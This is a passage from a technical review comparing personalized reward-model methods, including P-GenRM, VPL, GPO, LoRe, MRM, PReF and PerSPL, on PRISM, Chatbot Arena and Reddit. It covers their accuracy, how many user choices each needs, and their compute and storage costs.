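The researchers also varied the number of prototypes, combining eight of the user's own profiles with four borrowed ones. Accuracy on Arena rose from 72.7% with no prototypes to 74.3% with 50. However, the result with no prototypes used only a single profile, so part of the increase comes from averaging several of the user's own. The user's eight profiles alone scored 73.6%, slightly more than the same eight plus four borrowed ones when there were 25 or 125 prototypes.

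Chen and colleagues tried a simpler form of borrowing on PRISM. They trained a model on the participants whose stated priorities most resembled the user's, and it was 0.11 points less accurate than a model trained on everyone. People who say they value the same qualities don't necessarily choose the same replies, so matching people on profiles inferred from their choices, as P-GenRM does, may work better.

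### Did P-GenRM receive more than past choices?

GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe learn only from choices, but PRISM also contains participants' written instructions for an ideal chatbot. After each conversation, participants also rated how much qualities such as fluency and factuality had mattered when they chose the best opening reply.

P-GenRM's first published prompt contains both the written instructions and the ratings. o3 used this prompt to write the training examples, and the researchers also name it in their tests of untrained judges. The second prompt, for reinforcement learning, contains only past choices, and the researchers describe stated preferences as "supervision during training rather than a dependence during inference". Their formula for the test-time step also lists only the question, the past choices, the replies and the inferred profile.

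So the trained P-GenRM most likely received only choices at test time, but *P-GenRM* never states which prompt produced the PRISM scores. The paper's general definition of the model includes stated preferences as an input, and the two example profiles for the participant who asked about music and morality quote that person's written instructions and ratings.

If the untrained judges received the published prompt, however, o3's 63.9% on PRISM partly reflects what participants said about themselves. This would explain why per-question profiles gained so much more over SynthesizeMe on PRISM than on Arena, whose users stated no preferences. In that case, the Arena gains of one to two points are the better estimate of what a per-question profile adds.

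The extra information could also affect the main result. In a preliminary test on 15% of PRISM, o3 was 64.0% accurate with an inferred profile and 66.2% accurate when it also had the written instructions and ratings. This 2.2-point gain is about as large as P-GenRM's single-profile lead over the shared model on PRISM. Participants gave the ratings after the whole conversation, so if the past choices include earlier turns of the conversation being tested, their ratings contain information from after the choice the model has to predict.

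Chen and colleagues found much less value in such information. Adding stated priorities to their model of PRISM ratings produced no detectable gain, and adding participants' reasons from other conversations lowered accuracy by 0.17 points. The best source of personal information added 0.13 points, while a better model with no personal information added 1.11. Chen and colleagues used simple measurements of the text, such as length and the number of lists, and a language model can probably extract more from a written instruction. But their results make it less likely that extra inputs account for all of P-GenRM's lead on PRISM.

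Arena avoids this problem because it has no stated preferences to supply, so P-GenRM's 5.5-point lead there can't come from extra inputs at test time. However, the lead was measured on only about 280 comparisons, and P-GenRM was trained on examples from o3 that the shared model did not have.

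## Tests under equal conditions, and against a model that ignores the user

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method and test it on their own version of the data. VPL's scores on PRISM show how much the version matters:

| Tested by | Starting model | Test pairs | VPL | Shared reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | PersonalRewardBench | 58.2% | 64.3% |
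| *P-GenRM* | Llama 3.1 8B | PersonalRewardBench | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| Nam and colleagues | 0.5B language model | New conversations with seen users | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | Embeddings from an 8B reward model | Users with at least six conversations | 64.3% | 64.4% |

Model size doesn't explain the six-point spread in scores, since VPL did better with 0.5 billion parameters than with 8 billion. The choice of test pairs probably matters most. Cai and colleagues kept the easier pairs that PersonalRewardBench filters out, which also raised SynthesizeMe's score.

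In the last row, VPL also had the advantage of embeddings from Skywork-Reward, a public reward model already trained on other preference data. Skywork-Reward was right on 59.5% of these PRISM pairs before any training on PRISM, a higher accuracy than VPL reached on PersonalRewardBench after training.

Methods therefore can't be ranked by comparing scores from different papers. VPL's 64.3% is higher than the 62.9% that PLUS scored for seen users, yet PLUS beat VPL by 2.5 points when Nam and colleagues tested both. A method's lead over the shared model in the same paper is more informative, but only if both models learned from the same data. They did not in the first two rows, where the shared model trained on the unfiltered datasets. When both use the same data and embeddings, VPL does about as well as the shared model, instead of trailing it by five or six points.

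### Learning where a user's weights should start

The fourth row comes from a January 2026 paper that introduces Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), a low-rank reward model with two shared functions. MRM's new feature is the starting point for each user's weights.

Suppose the user in the running example has made only choice 4, picking a briefer reply over a better-sourced one. A gradient step from weights of (0, 0) leads to (0.5, −0.5), which represents a user who dislikes sources. If most people like brevity and sources about equally, (1, 1) is a better starting point. The same step then leads to (1.5, 0.5), which represents a user who likes both but cares more about brevity.

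Cai and colleagues learn the starting weights w₀ with a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. In each training round, they use 10% of a user's training comparisons to take one step,

w_u = w₀ − α∇L(w₀),

where L is the Bradley–Terry penalty on those comparisons and α is the step size. They then measure the penalty on the other 90% with the new weights, and adjust both w₀ and the shared functions to reduce it. By the chain rule, the gradient for w₀ is (I − αH)g, where g is the gradient on the 90% and H contains the second derivatives of L. Training therefore looks for a point from which one step tends to end well, which need not be the average user's weights.

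MRM also gives more influence to users whose choices it predicts badly. It multiplies a user's penalty ℓ by σ((ℓ − τ)/γ), where τ is the median penalty in the batch and γ is 0.5. If two users have penalties of 0.9 and 0.5, the median is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. This should help people with unusual tastes, but it also gives more influence to people who choose inconsistently, and the penalty alone can't distinguish the two groups.

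### Twenty splits on the same embeddings

Cai and colleagues followed the design of LoRe's tests on PRISM and Reddit, including the 20 random splits of users into seen and unseen groups. Each seen Reddit labeler again supplied 100 or 150 choices for training. Most methods used the same Skywork-Reward embeddings. SynthesizeMe used Llama 3.1 8B instead, and because it takes so many resources to run, they tested it on only a random quarter of each user's pairs.

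| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 choices | Reddit, 150 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Shared reward model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, LLM judge | 63.7% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| SynthesizeMe, trained reward model | 64.4% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
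| MRM | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| MRM, newer Skywork-Reward | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

These are averages over seen and unseen users. PAL's 64.5% is probably a misprint, because its separate scores for the two groups are 65.8% and 65.9%.

On PRISM, none of the earlier methods beat the shared model. Training on other participants' choices raised accuracy by almost five points over the original Skywork-Reward, and the best use of a participant's own choices added half a point. Every method also scored nearly the same on seen and unseen users, so having a person's choices in the training data made almost no difference.

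On Reddit, GPO and LoRe scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the shared model. Cai and colleagues call gains of this kind clear, but the scores varied by about as much or more between random divisions. MRM scored 1.0 and 1.2 points higher than the shared model.

The comparison in the last row is unequal because the newer Skywork-Reward is more accurate before any training, by 0.8 points on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit, and Cai and colleagues did not train a shared model on its embeddings. They mark only this version of MRM as significantly better than its rivals, so MRM's half-point lead on PRISM in the fairer comparison is not reported as significant.

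LoRe's 63.0% is well below the 71.0% reported in the LoRe paper. A bug in that paper's preprocessing code probably inflated the higher figure. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore identify the chosen reply by its lack of brackets. When they fixed the bug, accuracy in their own runs fell from about 98% to 59%.

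### How much of MRM's lead is personal?

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of MRM, and measured accuracy for unseen PRISM users:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9% |
| No extra influence for badly predicted users | 64.5% |
| A single network in place of the two shared functions | 63.8% |
| No meta-learning | 63.1% |

Without meta-learning, MRM did as well as LoRe but worse than the shared model, which scored 64.2% for the same users. The learned starting weights mostly made up for the accuracy lost by fitting separate weights to people who supply few choices. More than half of MRM's remaining lead over the shared model came from giving badly predicted users extra influence. A developer could train a shared model with the same reweighting, but Cai and colleagues did not test one.

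Replacing one shared function with two helped only slightly, and adding more did not noticeably help. A model with one function and a positive weight ranks every pair the same way for everyone, so the small improvement again suggests that the personal part contributes little.

The published settings also let users' weights differ only slightly. On PRISM, each user's weights take one step with a learning rate of 0.001. Cai and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, however strong the evidence. If the starting weights were near (1, 1), every user's weights would stay within about 0.001 of them, and the model would rank almost all pairs the same way for everybody. Smaller starting weights or functions with very large outputs would allow rankings to vary more. Accuracy did rise as new users supplied more choices, so the step probably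 has some effect, but nobody has tested MRM by giving one user's weights to another.

### The worst-served users

Average accuracy can hide users for whom a model works badly, so Cai and colleagues ranked users by accuracy and averaged over those at the bottom. For unseen PRISM users, MRM was right 37.9% of the time for the worst-served tenth, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. It beat every other method on all three measures, on both PRISM and Reddit. Giving badly predicted users extra influence improved these PRISM figures by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, while meta-learning improved them by about two.

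Luck alone could produce scores below 50%, so they don't show that the model has these people's tastes backwards. Suppose MRM had a 65% chance of being right on any pair from any user, and each user had ten test pairs. The unluckiest tenth of users would average 37%, the unluckiest fifth 44% and the unluckiest half 53%. These figures almost exactly match MRM's actual scores. Cai and colleagues don't give the number of test pairs per person, but VRF's test on PRISM had about nine per unseen user.

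The PRISM results give no evidence that some people are harder to predict than others, and a method can improve its score for the "worst" users just by being slightly more accurate for everyone. The Reddit labelers have thousands of test pairs each, which removes most of the luck from their scores, but the worst tenth of 40 labelers is only four people.

### Replies written to meet or miss one person's needs

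When people choose between replies, it is hard to tell how much of their preference was personal. *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) avoids this problem by constructing its pairs of replies. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different person and listed with about five things that person needed from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covered these needs and another that deliberately avoided them. The first counts as the preferred reply.

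Human annotators gave the preferred replies 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's needs, and the others 1.4 to 1.5. They also rated the preferred replies slightly more helpful in general, at about 4.9 against 4.3 to 4.6. That difference helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash picked the right reply 65–76% of the time with no information about the person. Style also helps identify the preferred reply. A simple classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", was right 61–65% of the time. With the list of needs in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98–99% of the time, so the pairs are easy to judge when the person's needs are given.

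The researchers trained five reward models on Chatbot Arena choices and tested each with and without a persona, which a language model had written from the person's past questions. These are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas:

| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
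| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The persona raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and subject area with the 8B model, but in only five with the 3B model. Most of the changes are about two points or less, which is close to the margin of error for 2,830 pairs. The large changes are PAL's, and they go in opposite directions. The 3B shared model without a persona has the highest score in the table, 11 points above the same method with the 8B model. Differences between training runs or base models evidently affect accuracy much more here than the persona does.

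According to the paper's account of the training, the shared model and SynthesizeMe still received some profile text in the "no persona" condition, so their results show only what a summary adds to that text. GPO's version without a persona received only the question and the replies. Its gains of one to two points with a persona are therefore the cleanest measure of what a persona contributes, though they are close to the margin of error.

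The benchmark also provides little evidence about learning from choices, because each person has one question and no past comparisons. The researchers had to rebuild VPL and PAL to read a text profile, so the scores don't measure the original methods. Off-the-shelf reward models did worse when the person's past questions were added directly to the prompt. When a separately trained model first turned those questions into a list of likely needs, the reward models regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it.

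### Choosing among 64 explanations

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, compared six personalized methods on XRec, a dataset in which a language model explains why a product or business suits a particular person. For each case, Qwen2.5 7B wrote 64 explanations with a summary of the person in its prompt, and each method picked one. They scored the chosen explanation with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording appears in the same order in a text based on the person's own review. A score of 1 means the two texts are identical.

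XRec has no recorded choices, so the researchers constructed comparisons from up to eight of each person's earlier cases. In each comparison of two explanations, the one closer to the person's own text counted as preferred. VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe all used the same embeddings. The researchers' own small ranking model received only the written summary of the person, not the comparisons.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
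|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| Ranking model, no choices | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| LLM judge, no persona | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

GPO came first on all three sites, and VPL tied with the ranking model that had seen no choices. SynthesizeMe did little better than picking at random, and its persona made almost no difference to the judge.

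Ma and colleagues then gave each user another user's fitted weights or past choices. No trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008. GPO's lead of about 0.005 over the ranking model is at least six times that, so the lead can't come from knowing the particular user. GPO may simply be a better ranking method, or examples from anyone may teach it what such explanations should look like.

Ma and colleagues argue that the language model had already used the summary to personalize all 64 explanations, which left few personal differences to choose between. This seems plausible, and it makes the result less applicable to chatbots that write their replies without such a summary. Similarity to a review is also a poor measure of preference, since a person might prefer an explanation unlike their own writing.

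### Scoring users with somebody else's preferences

*Reward Basis Decomposition* (Eldagla and colleagues, November 2026) uses the same kind of swap as its main test. Weights fitted to one person's choices also capture tastes that most people share, so they can predict well without containing anything personal. For example, another user with weights of (1, 2) cares more about sources than the user in the running example, but those weights still predict three of the first user's four choices. Only the gap in accuracy between a person's own weights and someone else's measures what is specific to that person.

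Eldagla and colleagues give each user the weights w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's deviation from it. Together with the shared functions, a user's weights define one direction in the space of reply embeddings, and replies further along it score higher. They predict each person's held-out choices with the direction fitted to that person, then with one fitted to another user chosen at random. They also set every δ_u to zero, which gives all users the same model without retraining.

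| Data | Gain from a user's own direction over another user's |
|---|---|
| Simulated users with planted tastes | 40 points |
| PRISM | about 0 |
| Community Alignment | about 0 |

Community Alignment contains choices by 15,000 people in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 of these people, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and with that many comparisons per person, a shortage of data is a much weaker explanation than it is on PRISM. The deviations still didn't help when they looked only at people with at least 250 comparisons, or when they removed the penalty that keeps the deviations small.

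The shared part did help, beating the original Skywork-Reward by three points on Community Alignment and, in a separate run on PRISM, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%. Cai and colleagues found a similar gain on PRISM, where their shared model beat an earlier version of Skywork-Reward by about five points. Two teams using different methods thus found that nearly all the gain on PRISM comes from learning what participants have in common.

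A result of zero could also mean that the method can't detect personal tastes. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in the PRISM embeddings, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. A direction fitted only to one user's choices was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for a direction fitted to everyone's.

However, the planted preference was very strong. It shifted each pair along one direction by half the typical distance between two replies. If that distance were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, two replies would differ by only 1/64 of it along any one direction, so the planted shift was about 30 times larger. The check shows that the method would have found a strong, simple preference, but a real one could be much fainter. It could also depend on the topic, which a single direction per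 user can't represent. Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that their model found no useful personal signal, and leave open whether the data contain one.

The best evidence of a personal signal on PRISM is still that P-GenRM lost eight points when it used similar users' profiles instead of the user's own. But most of that loss came from following the wrong profile, since *P-GenRM* reports that the model with the user's own profiles scored only 2.5 points higher than a shared model that ignores the user.

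## How many choices each method needs

A person who picks one of two replies supplies at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question that could go either way. Real choices supply less, because people misread, misclick and judge differently from day to day. If a share e of someone's choices go against their usual taste at random, the most that one choice can reveal about that taste is

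1 + e·log₂ e + (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) bits.

At e = 25%, the limit is 0.19 bits per choice, so five choices together carry less than one bit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users err this often whenever one reply's score leads by 1.1 points, so this error rate doesn't imply unusual carelessness.

The limit determines the fewest choices from which any method could reliably identify a user's type:

| Choices that go against the user's taste | Bits per choice | Two types | Four types | 8,192 types |
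|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 6 | 11 | 69 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 35 | 69 | 448 |

The last column matches Barreto and colleagues' test of reward features, in which each simulated user liked or disliked 13 properties of a reply. Identifying one of these users takes 13 bits, but ten choices provide at most ten, so the method reached its 70.5% accuracy with only partial knowledge of each user.

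Methods rarely reach these limits. A choice between a sensible reply and a nonsensical one reveals almost nothing about the individual, since nearly everyone would choose the same way. Later choices also partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. If two types of user disagree on every pair and err 25% of the time, five choices carry about 0.6 bits in total, rather than the 0.94 they would carry without this overlap. The majority of past choices still identifies the type correctly 75% of the time with one choice, 84% with three and 90% with five.

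### What a method assumes before the first choice

With so little evidence, predictions from a few choices depend mostly on what the method already assumes about people.

An LLM judge relies on a language model's general knowledge, as does SynthesizeMe when it writes personas. In the running example, the user's first choice was the shorter answer about descaling a kettle, from which the judge can guess that the user wants quick practical instructions. The guess needs no other preference data, but it may be a stereotype.

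VPL, GPO, FSPO and PLUS learn their assumptions from other users. If most training users who liked brevity also disliked jokes, a new user's choice of one short reply is also evidence that they dislike jokes. P-GenRM combines this kind of training with a language model's general knowledge.

Low-rank reward models base their assumptions about a new user on the shared functions. With two functions and weights that sum to one, LoRe only has to fit one number for each new user, so it can learn from few choices. MRM also learns the starting weights from other users.

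### Accuracy as choices accumulate

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe with two to 15 past choices per user, using the 70B Llama model on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points per added choice, and five choices were enough to beat the judge with no information about the user. The shared reward model of the same size led SynthesizeMe by 9.5 points in the main test. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate, closing that gap would take about a dozen more choices from each user.

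However, the users tested change along the curve, because at each point Ryan and colleagues kept only those with at least that many past choices. Half of the Arena users have seven comparisons or fewer in total, so the right-hand end describes a small group of frequent visitors, who may be easier to predict for other reasons. Testing the same frequent visitors with two, five and 15 of their choices would remove this problem.

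PRISM did not show the same improvement. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because participants had only five or six conversations each, so extra comparisons mostly came from longer discussions of the same topics. Comparisons made from the same set of ratings also overlap heavily.

P-GenRM's curve on Arena is much steeper:

| Past choices | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 |
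| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

*P-GenRM* argues that three choices are the minimum for judging whether a preference is consistent. The example with two types of user gives this some support. A second choice doesn't help on average, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. A third choice breaks the tie and raises prediction accuracy from 62.5% to 67.2%, but a fourth adds nothing because ties are possible again.

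With one past choice, P-GenRM scored more than seven points below the shared reward model, which scored 67.2% on the same benchmark with no information about the user. A lack of information can't easily explain this gap, because a model with one past choice could ignore that choice and predict what most people like. The researchers trained a separate model for each number of choices, so part of the rise in scores with more choices may reflect how well each training run went.

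A curve is most useful for showing how many choices a method needs to overtake a model that ignores the user. On Arena, P-GenRM overtakes such a model between two and three choices. For simulated users, reward features did worse than the shared model with five choices and better with ten. FSPO's replies were no better than the unpersonalized model's with four examples, but clearly better with eight. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, PReF needs only five answers from a new simulated user.

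### Do fitted weights catch up with encoders?

Two teams disagree about which methods benefit most from additional choices. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe's accuracy for new users rose steadily on every dataset as they added choices, while VPL and PAL hardly improved. They report that the user vectors in VPL and PAL also barely changed. For VPL, this is what one would expect from a collapsed encoder.

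Cai and colleagues found nearly the reverse. GPO and VPL were more accurate than the methods that fit separate weights for each user, and LoRe improved noticeably only when it had more choices. Their main results fit this pattern. On PRISM, where new users supply only a few conversations, LoRe scored 63.1% for them, compared with 64.2% for GPO and 64.0% for VPL. On Reddit, with 50 choices per new user and 100 per seen user, LoRe scored 68.6%, GPO 68.0% and VPL 67.7%. However, LoRe's lead on Reddit is smaller than the variation between random splits, and the datasets differ in much more than the number of choices.

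The test by Cai and colleagues is more reliable, because a bug probably inflated LoRe's original results. Its results also make sense, because LoRe fits a new user's weights from scratch, and a few unrepresentative choices can make those weights very inaccurate. An encoder, by contrast, has learned from other users how much to rely on a few choices. MRM performed best at every number of choices, and its lead was largest with the fewest, where its learned starting weights matter most.

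PReF's own comparison, which used simulated users, also shows fitted weights improving for longer:

| Answers from a new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The margins of error are about two points, so PReF and VPL are level at five answers and PReF is ahead at 20. The PReF paper concludes that methods like VPL have trouble using many examples. On simulated PRISM participants, PReF's win rate rose from 76.7% after five answers to 80.2% after ten.

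These curves can't be combined into one ranking. PReF labels the figures in its table as win rates but describes them in the text as AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Neither measure is comparable with pairwise accuracy. The amount of information in a choice also varies between tests. An Arena vote usually comes from a new conversation, several PRISM comparisons can come from a single prompt, and a simulated user may never make a mistake. Ten error-free choices can carry as much information as 53 choices with a 25% error rate.

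### Asking more informative questions

Most methods use whatever choices a person happens to have made. PReF instead selects each question in light of the earlier answers, an approach called active learning. Let w be the user's fitted weights and d the difference between two replies' scores on the shared functions. PReF keeps a table of what the answers so far have revealed:

H = βI + Σ σ′(w · d) d dᵀ, summed over the answered questions.

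Here I is the identity matrix, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 when the model expects either answer equally and close to zero when it is sure of the answer, so predictable answers add little to H. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

u(d) = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d).

This is large when d points in a direction that earlier questions have hardly tested. Each round then has four steps:

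1. Fit w to the answers so far.
2. Find the direction v with the greatest uncertainty, which is the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue.
3. Have a language model write two replies to a prompt, one with scores close to ½v and the other with scores close to −½v.
4. Record which reply the user prefers, and repeat.

Suppose the user in the running example has made only choice 1, where the replies differed by one unit of brevity. With β = 1, the fitted weights are about (0.40, 0), and H has entries of 1.24 for brevity and 1 for sources. The uncertainty for a one-unit difference is 0.90 in brevity and 1 in sources. PReF would therefore ask about sources next, using two equally long replies.

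If the user picks the better-sourced reply, the weights become (0.40, 0.40) and both entries are 1.24, so every direction is equally uncertain. PReF's rule therefore ranks a pair that trades brevity against sources the same as a pair in which the briefer reply is also better sourced. The model gives the two replies even odds in the first pair, but gives the briefer, better-sourced reply a 69% chance of being picked in the second. The first question is more informative because it tests which quality matters more to the user. PReF's rule doesn't account for this because it measures uncertainty about the gap in scores, not about the answer. VPL's selection by mutual information does take the answer into account, but it gives all new users the same questionnaire.

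PReF reports that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. In its simulations, 15 selected questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. This large reduction depends on a language model being able to write replies with the requested scores, and on people answering as consistently as simulated users do. Researchers also can't properly test the procedure on PRISM or Arena, because the participants aren't available to answer new questions.

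### Adding replies that nobody has judged

Language models can generate as many replies as needed, but a person has to choose between them. Xu, Wei and colleagues (October 2026) proposed *PerSPL* (Personalized Semi-supervised Preference Learning), which supplements each user's choices with unjudged replies. It predicts which of these replies the user would like and trains on those predictions.

A reward model isn't directly suited to this, because comparisons determine only the difference between two replies to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected replies score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both predictions are correct, but a rejected reply has 100 points and a chosen one has 1, so no single threshold separates good replies from bad ones. PerSPL adds a penalty on the square of each pair's average score,

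((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)².

This pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5 without changing which reply wins.

PerSPL then uses a user's comparisons to estimate the probability that a reply with a given score is one the user chose. This estimate never falls as the score rises. PerSPL labels an unjudged reply as liked if its estimate is above a threshold, set between 60% and 90% in the main tests, and as disliked if it is equally far below 50%, so a 60% threshold means disliked replies fall below 40%. It discards the rest. The same reply can therefore count as liked for one user and disliked for another. The reward model trains on both the real choices and these labels. PerSPL then updates the labels and retrains the model from scratch.

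Xu and colleagues combined this procedure with a low-rank reward model like LoRe's. One of their datasets, HelpSteer2, contains replies that people rated on five qualities, and simulated users weigh those ratings differently. The results for new users were:

| Test | Choices per new user | Shared reward model | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL without unjudged replies | Full PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
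| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 89.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | – | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Reddit, 100 choices per seen user | 50 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Reddit, 150 choices per seen user | 50 | 65.2% | 67.7% | 69.6% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12 | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | – | 81.0% |

PerSPL has the highest accuracy in every row, but training on the unjudged replies raised accuracy for new users by at most 0.6 points on HelpSteer2 and Reddit. Most of its lead over LoRe on Reddit must therefore come from other differences in training. Seen users gained more, between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Without the penalty on average scores, training on the unjudged replies lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

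The small gain is unsurprising, since a reply the user hasn't judged contains no information about the user. The model labels these replies with its own predictions, which can help it make better use of the user's existing choices and improve the functions that all users share, but can't add evidence about the user's taste.

The shared reward model is a weak baseline here. It scored 64.3% on Reddit, slightly below the public reward model that supplied its embeddings, whereas Cai and colleagues measured 67.8% for a shared model in a similar test. The Arena result is uncertain because it comes from 38 frequent users with 571 test comparisons in total, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of more than three points. Xu and colleagues also kept the easier pairs, which PersonalRewardBench removes, and this helps explain why their scores are so much higher than P-GenRM's.

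Accuracy changes little as the number of choices grows. On a version of HelpSteer2 with more varied users, increasing the choices per new user from 10 to 50 raised PerSPL's accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0%, while MRM scored 64.7% with both 10 and 50. Each simulated user in this dataset has only five weights, and ten choices were apparently enough to learn most of what the shared functions could express.

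PerSPL's lead over MRM grew when Xu and colleagues flipped some of the choices, reaching 6.7 points when they flipped half. But with half flipped, the choices carry no information, so that lead can't come from learning more about the users. Unjudged replies helped more when they came from the same language models as the judged ones. In a test on PersonalLLM with 20% of choices flipped, they added 3.2 points in that case, and 0.7 points when they all came from other models.

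### Hundreds of choices from one person

Ryan and colleagues typically had fewer than 25 comparisons per user. They wrote in 2025 that a company could learn from hundreds of conversations with each customer, but that academic researchers had no large, realistic dataset of this kind.

Eldagla and colleagues have since filled part of this gap. They had a median of 225 comparisons per person, and a person's own weights still predicted their choices no better than a stranger's weights did. But they tested only a low-rank model, so their result doesn't show how well a written summary, an encoder or an LLM judge could predict choices from the same histories.

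The Reddit labelers have about 3,750 comparisons each, but the tests by Bose, Cai and Xu and their colleagues give the models at most 150 from a seen labeler and 50 from a new one. Extending the curves to 1,000 choices would be straightforward, but it would reveal less than one might expect from so much data, because OpenAI trained these labelers to apply a common standard.

Long histories could change which method works best. In PReF's simulations, a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF, which is impractical for a user who has given ten answers but possible for one who has given several hundred. Such a model doesn't depend on a few shared functions being able to describe everyone. At a 25% error rate, 200 choices could provide up to 38 bits of information, far more than the 13 needed to identify one of 8,192 types. But someone who makes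 four choices a week would take almost a year to make that many, and their preferences could change in the meantime. Cai and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly treat a person's preferences as fixed.

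## What each method costs with many users

Personalization adds four kinds of work: training the shared models once, setting up each new user, scoring replies, and updating a user's representation after new choices. Scoring usually matters most, because an extra second of computation per reply recurs every time anyone uses the chatbot. An extra second per user during set-up is needed only once, and for a million users it totals about 278 hours on one GPU.

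### Training the shared parts

Methods that work on fixed embeddings need the least compute to train, because training changes only a small network or a few functions. Cai and colleagues trained MRM on an RTX A5000, a workstation GPU, and Ryan and colleagues trained GPO's transformer on a single A6000. Both methods rely on a large model that somebody else has already trained.

PLUS trains two language models together and has to write new summaries at every step, so Nam and colleagues used two to four H200 data-centre GPUs. P-GenRM used eight GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 32 for the 70-billion-parameter one. It also needed o3 to write the first training examples. SynthesizeMe doesn't train its judge. It took 30 trials to find a good instruction for writing personas, and that instruction works for every later user.

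These differences matter less as a service grows. A $10,000 training run adds one cent per user if there are a million users.

### Setting up one user

Suppose a new user has made ten choices, each between two 250-token replies to a 100-token prompt. Each comparison is then 600 tokens, and the whole history is 6,000.

An LLM judge that reads the raw history needs no set-up. VPL, GPO and the low-rank models need an embedding of each reply together with its prompt, which means processing 20 × 350 = 7,000 tokens. The service can skip this if it saved the embeddings when it first scored those replies. VPL then runs its encoder once, and a low-rank model fits 2 to 16 weights, neither of which takes noticeable time.

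A PLUS summarizer reads the user's 6,000-token history once and writes a summary of about 100 tokens. Rereading the raw history for every reply would take more compute in total from the second reply onwards.

SynthesizeMe's set-up is much more expensive. With ten comparisons, it uses about seven for guessing and three for checking, so one trial takes up to ten calls to the judge. It runs ten trials before writing the persona and ten afterwards:

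2 × 10 × (7 + 3) + 1 = 201 calls.

Each of the 200 judging calls includes a 600-token comparison, so setting up one user requires processing at least 120,000 tokens, or 20 times the user's whole history. The judge's written reasoning and the examples included in many calls add to that total. A million users would need about 200 million calls. Ryan and colleagues always take the model's most probable next token, so the guesses made before there is a persona should be the same in every trial, and reusing them would save about 60 calls per user. They found that using more than ten trials improved accuracy but took longer.

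For this reason, Cai and colleagues ran SynthesizeMe on only a quarter of the test pairs. They also left it out of their test with different numbers of choices because the examples no longer fit in the model's input.

### Scoring a reply

The next table continues the example. It assumes that each stored number takes two bytes and each token of text takes four.

| What represents the user | Tokens read to score one reply | Storage for a million users |
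|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shared reward model) | 350 | None |
| 2 to 16 low-rank weights | 350 | 4 to 32 MB |
| 512-number vector | 350 | 1 GB |
| 100-token summary | 450 | 0.4 GB |
| Ten raw comparisons | 6,350 | 24 GB |
| 20 reply embeddings of 4,096 numbers, for GPO | 350 | 164 GB |

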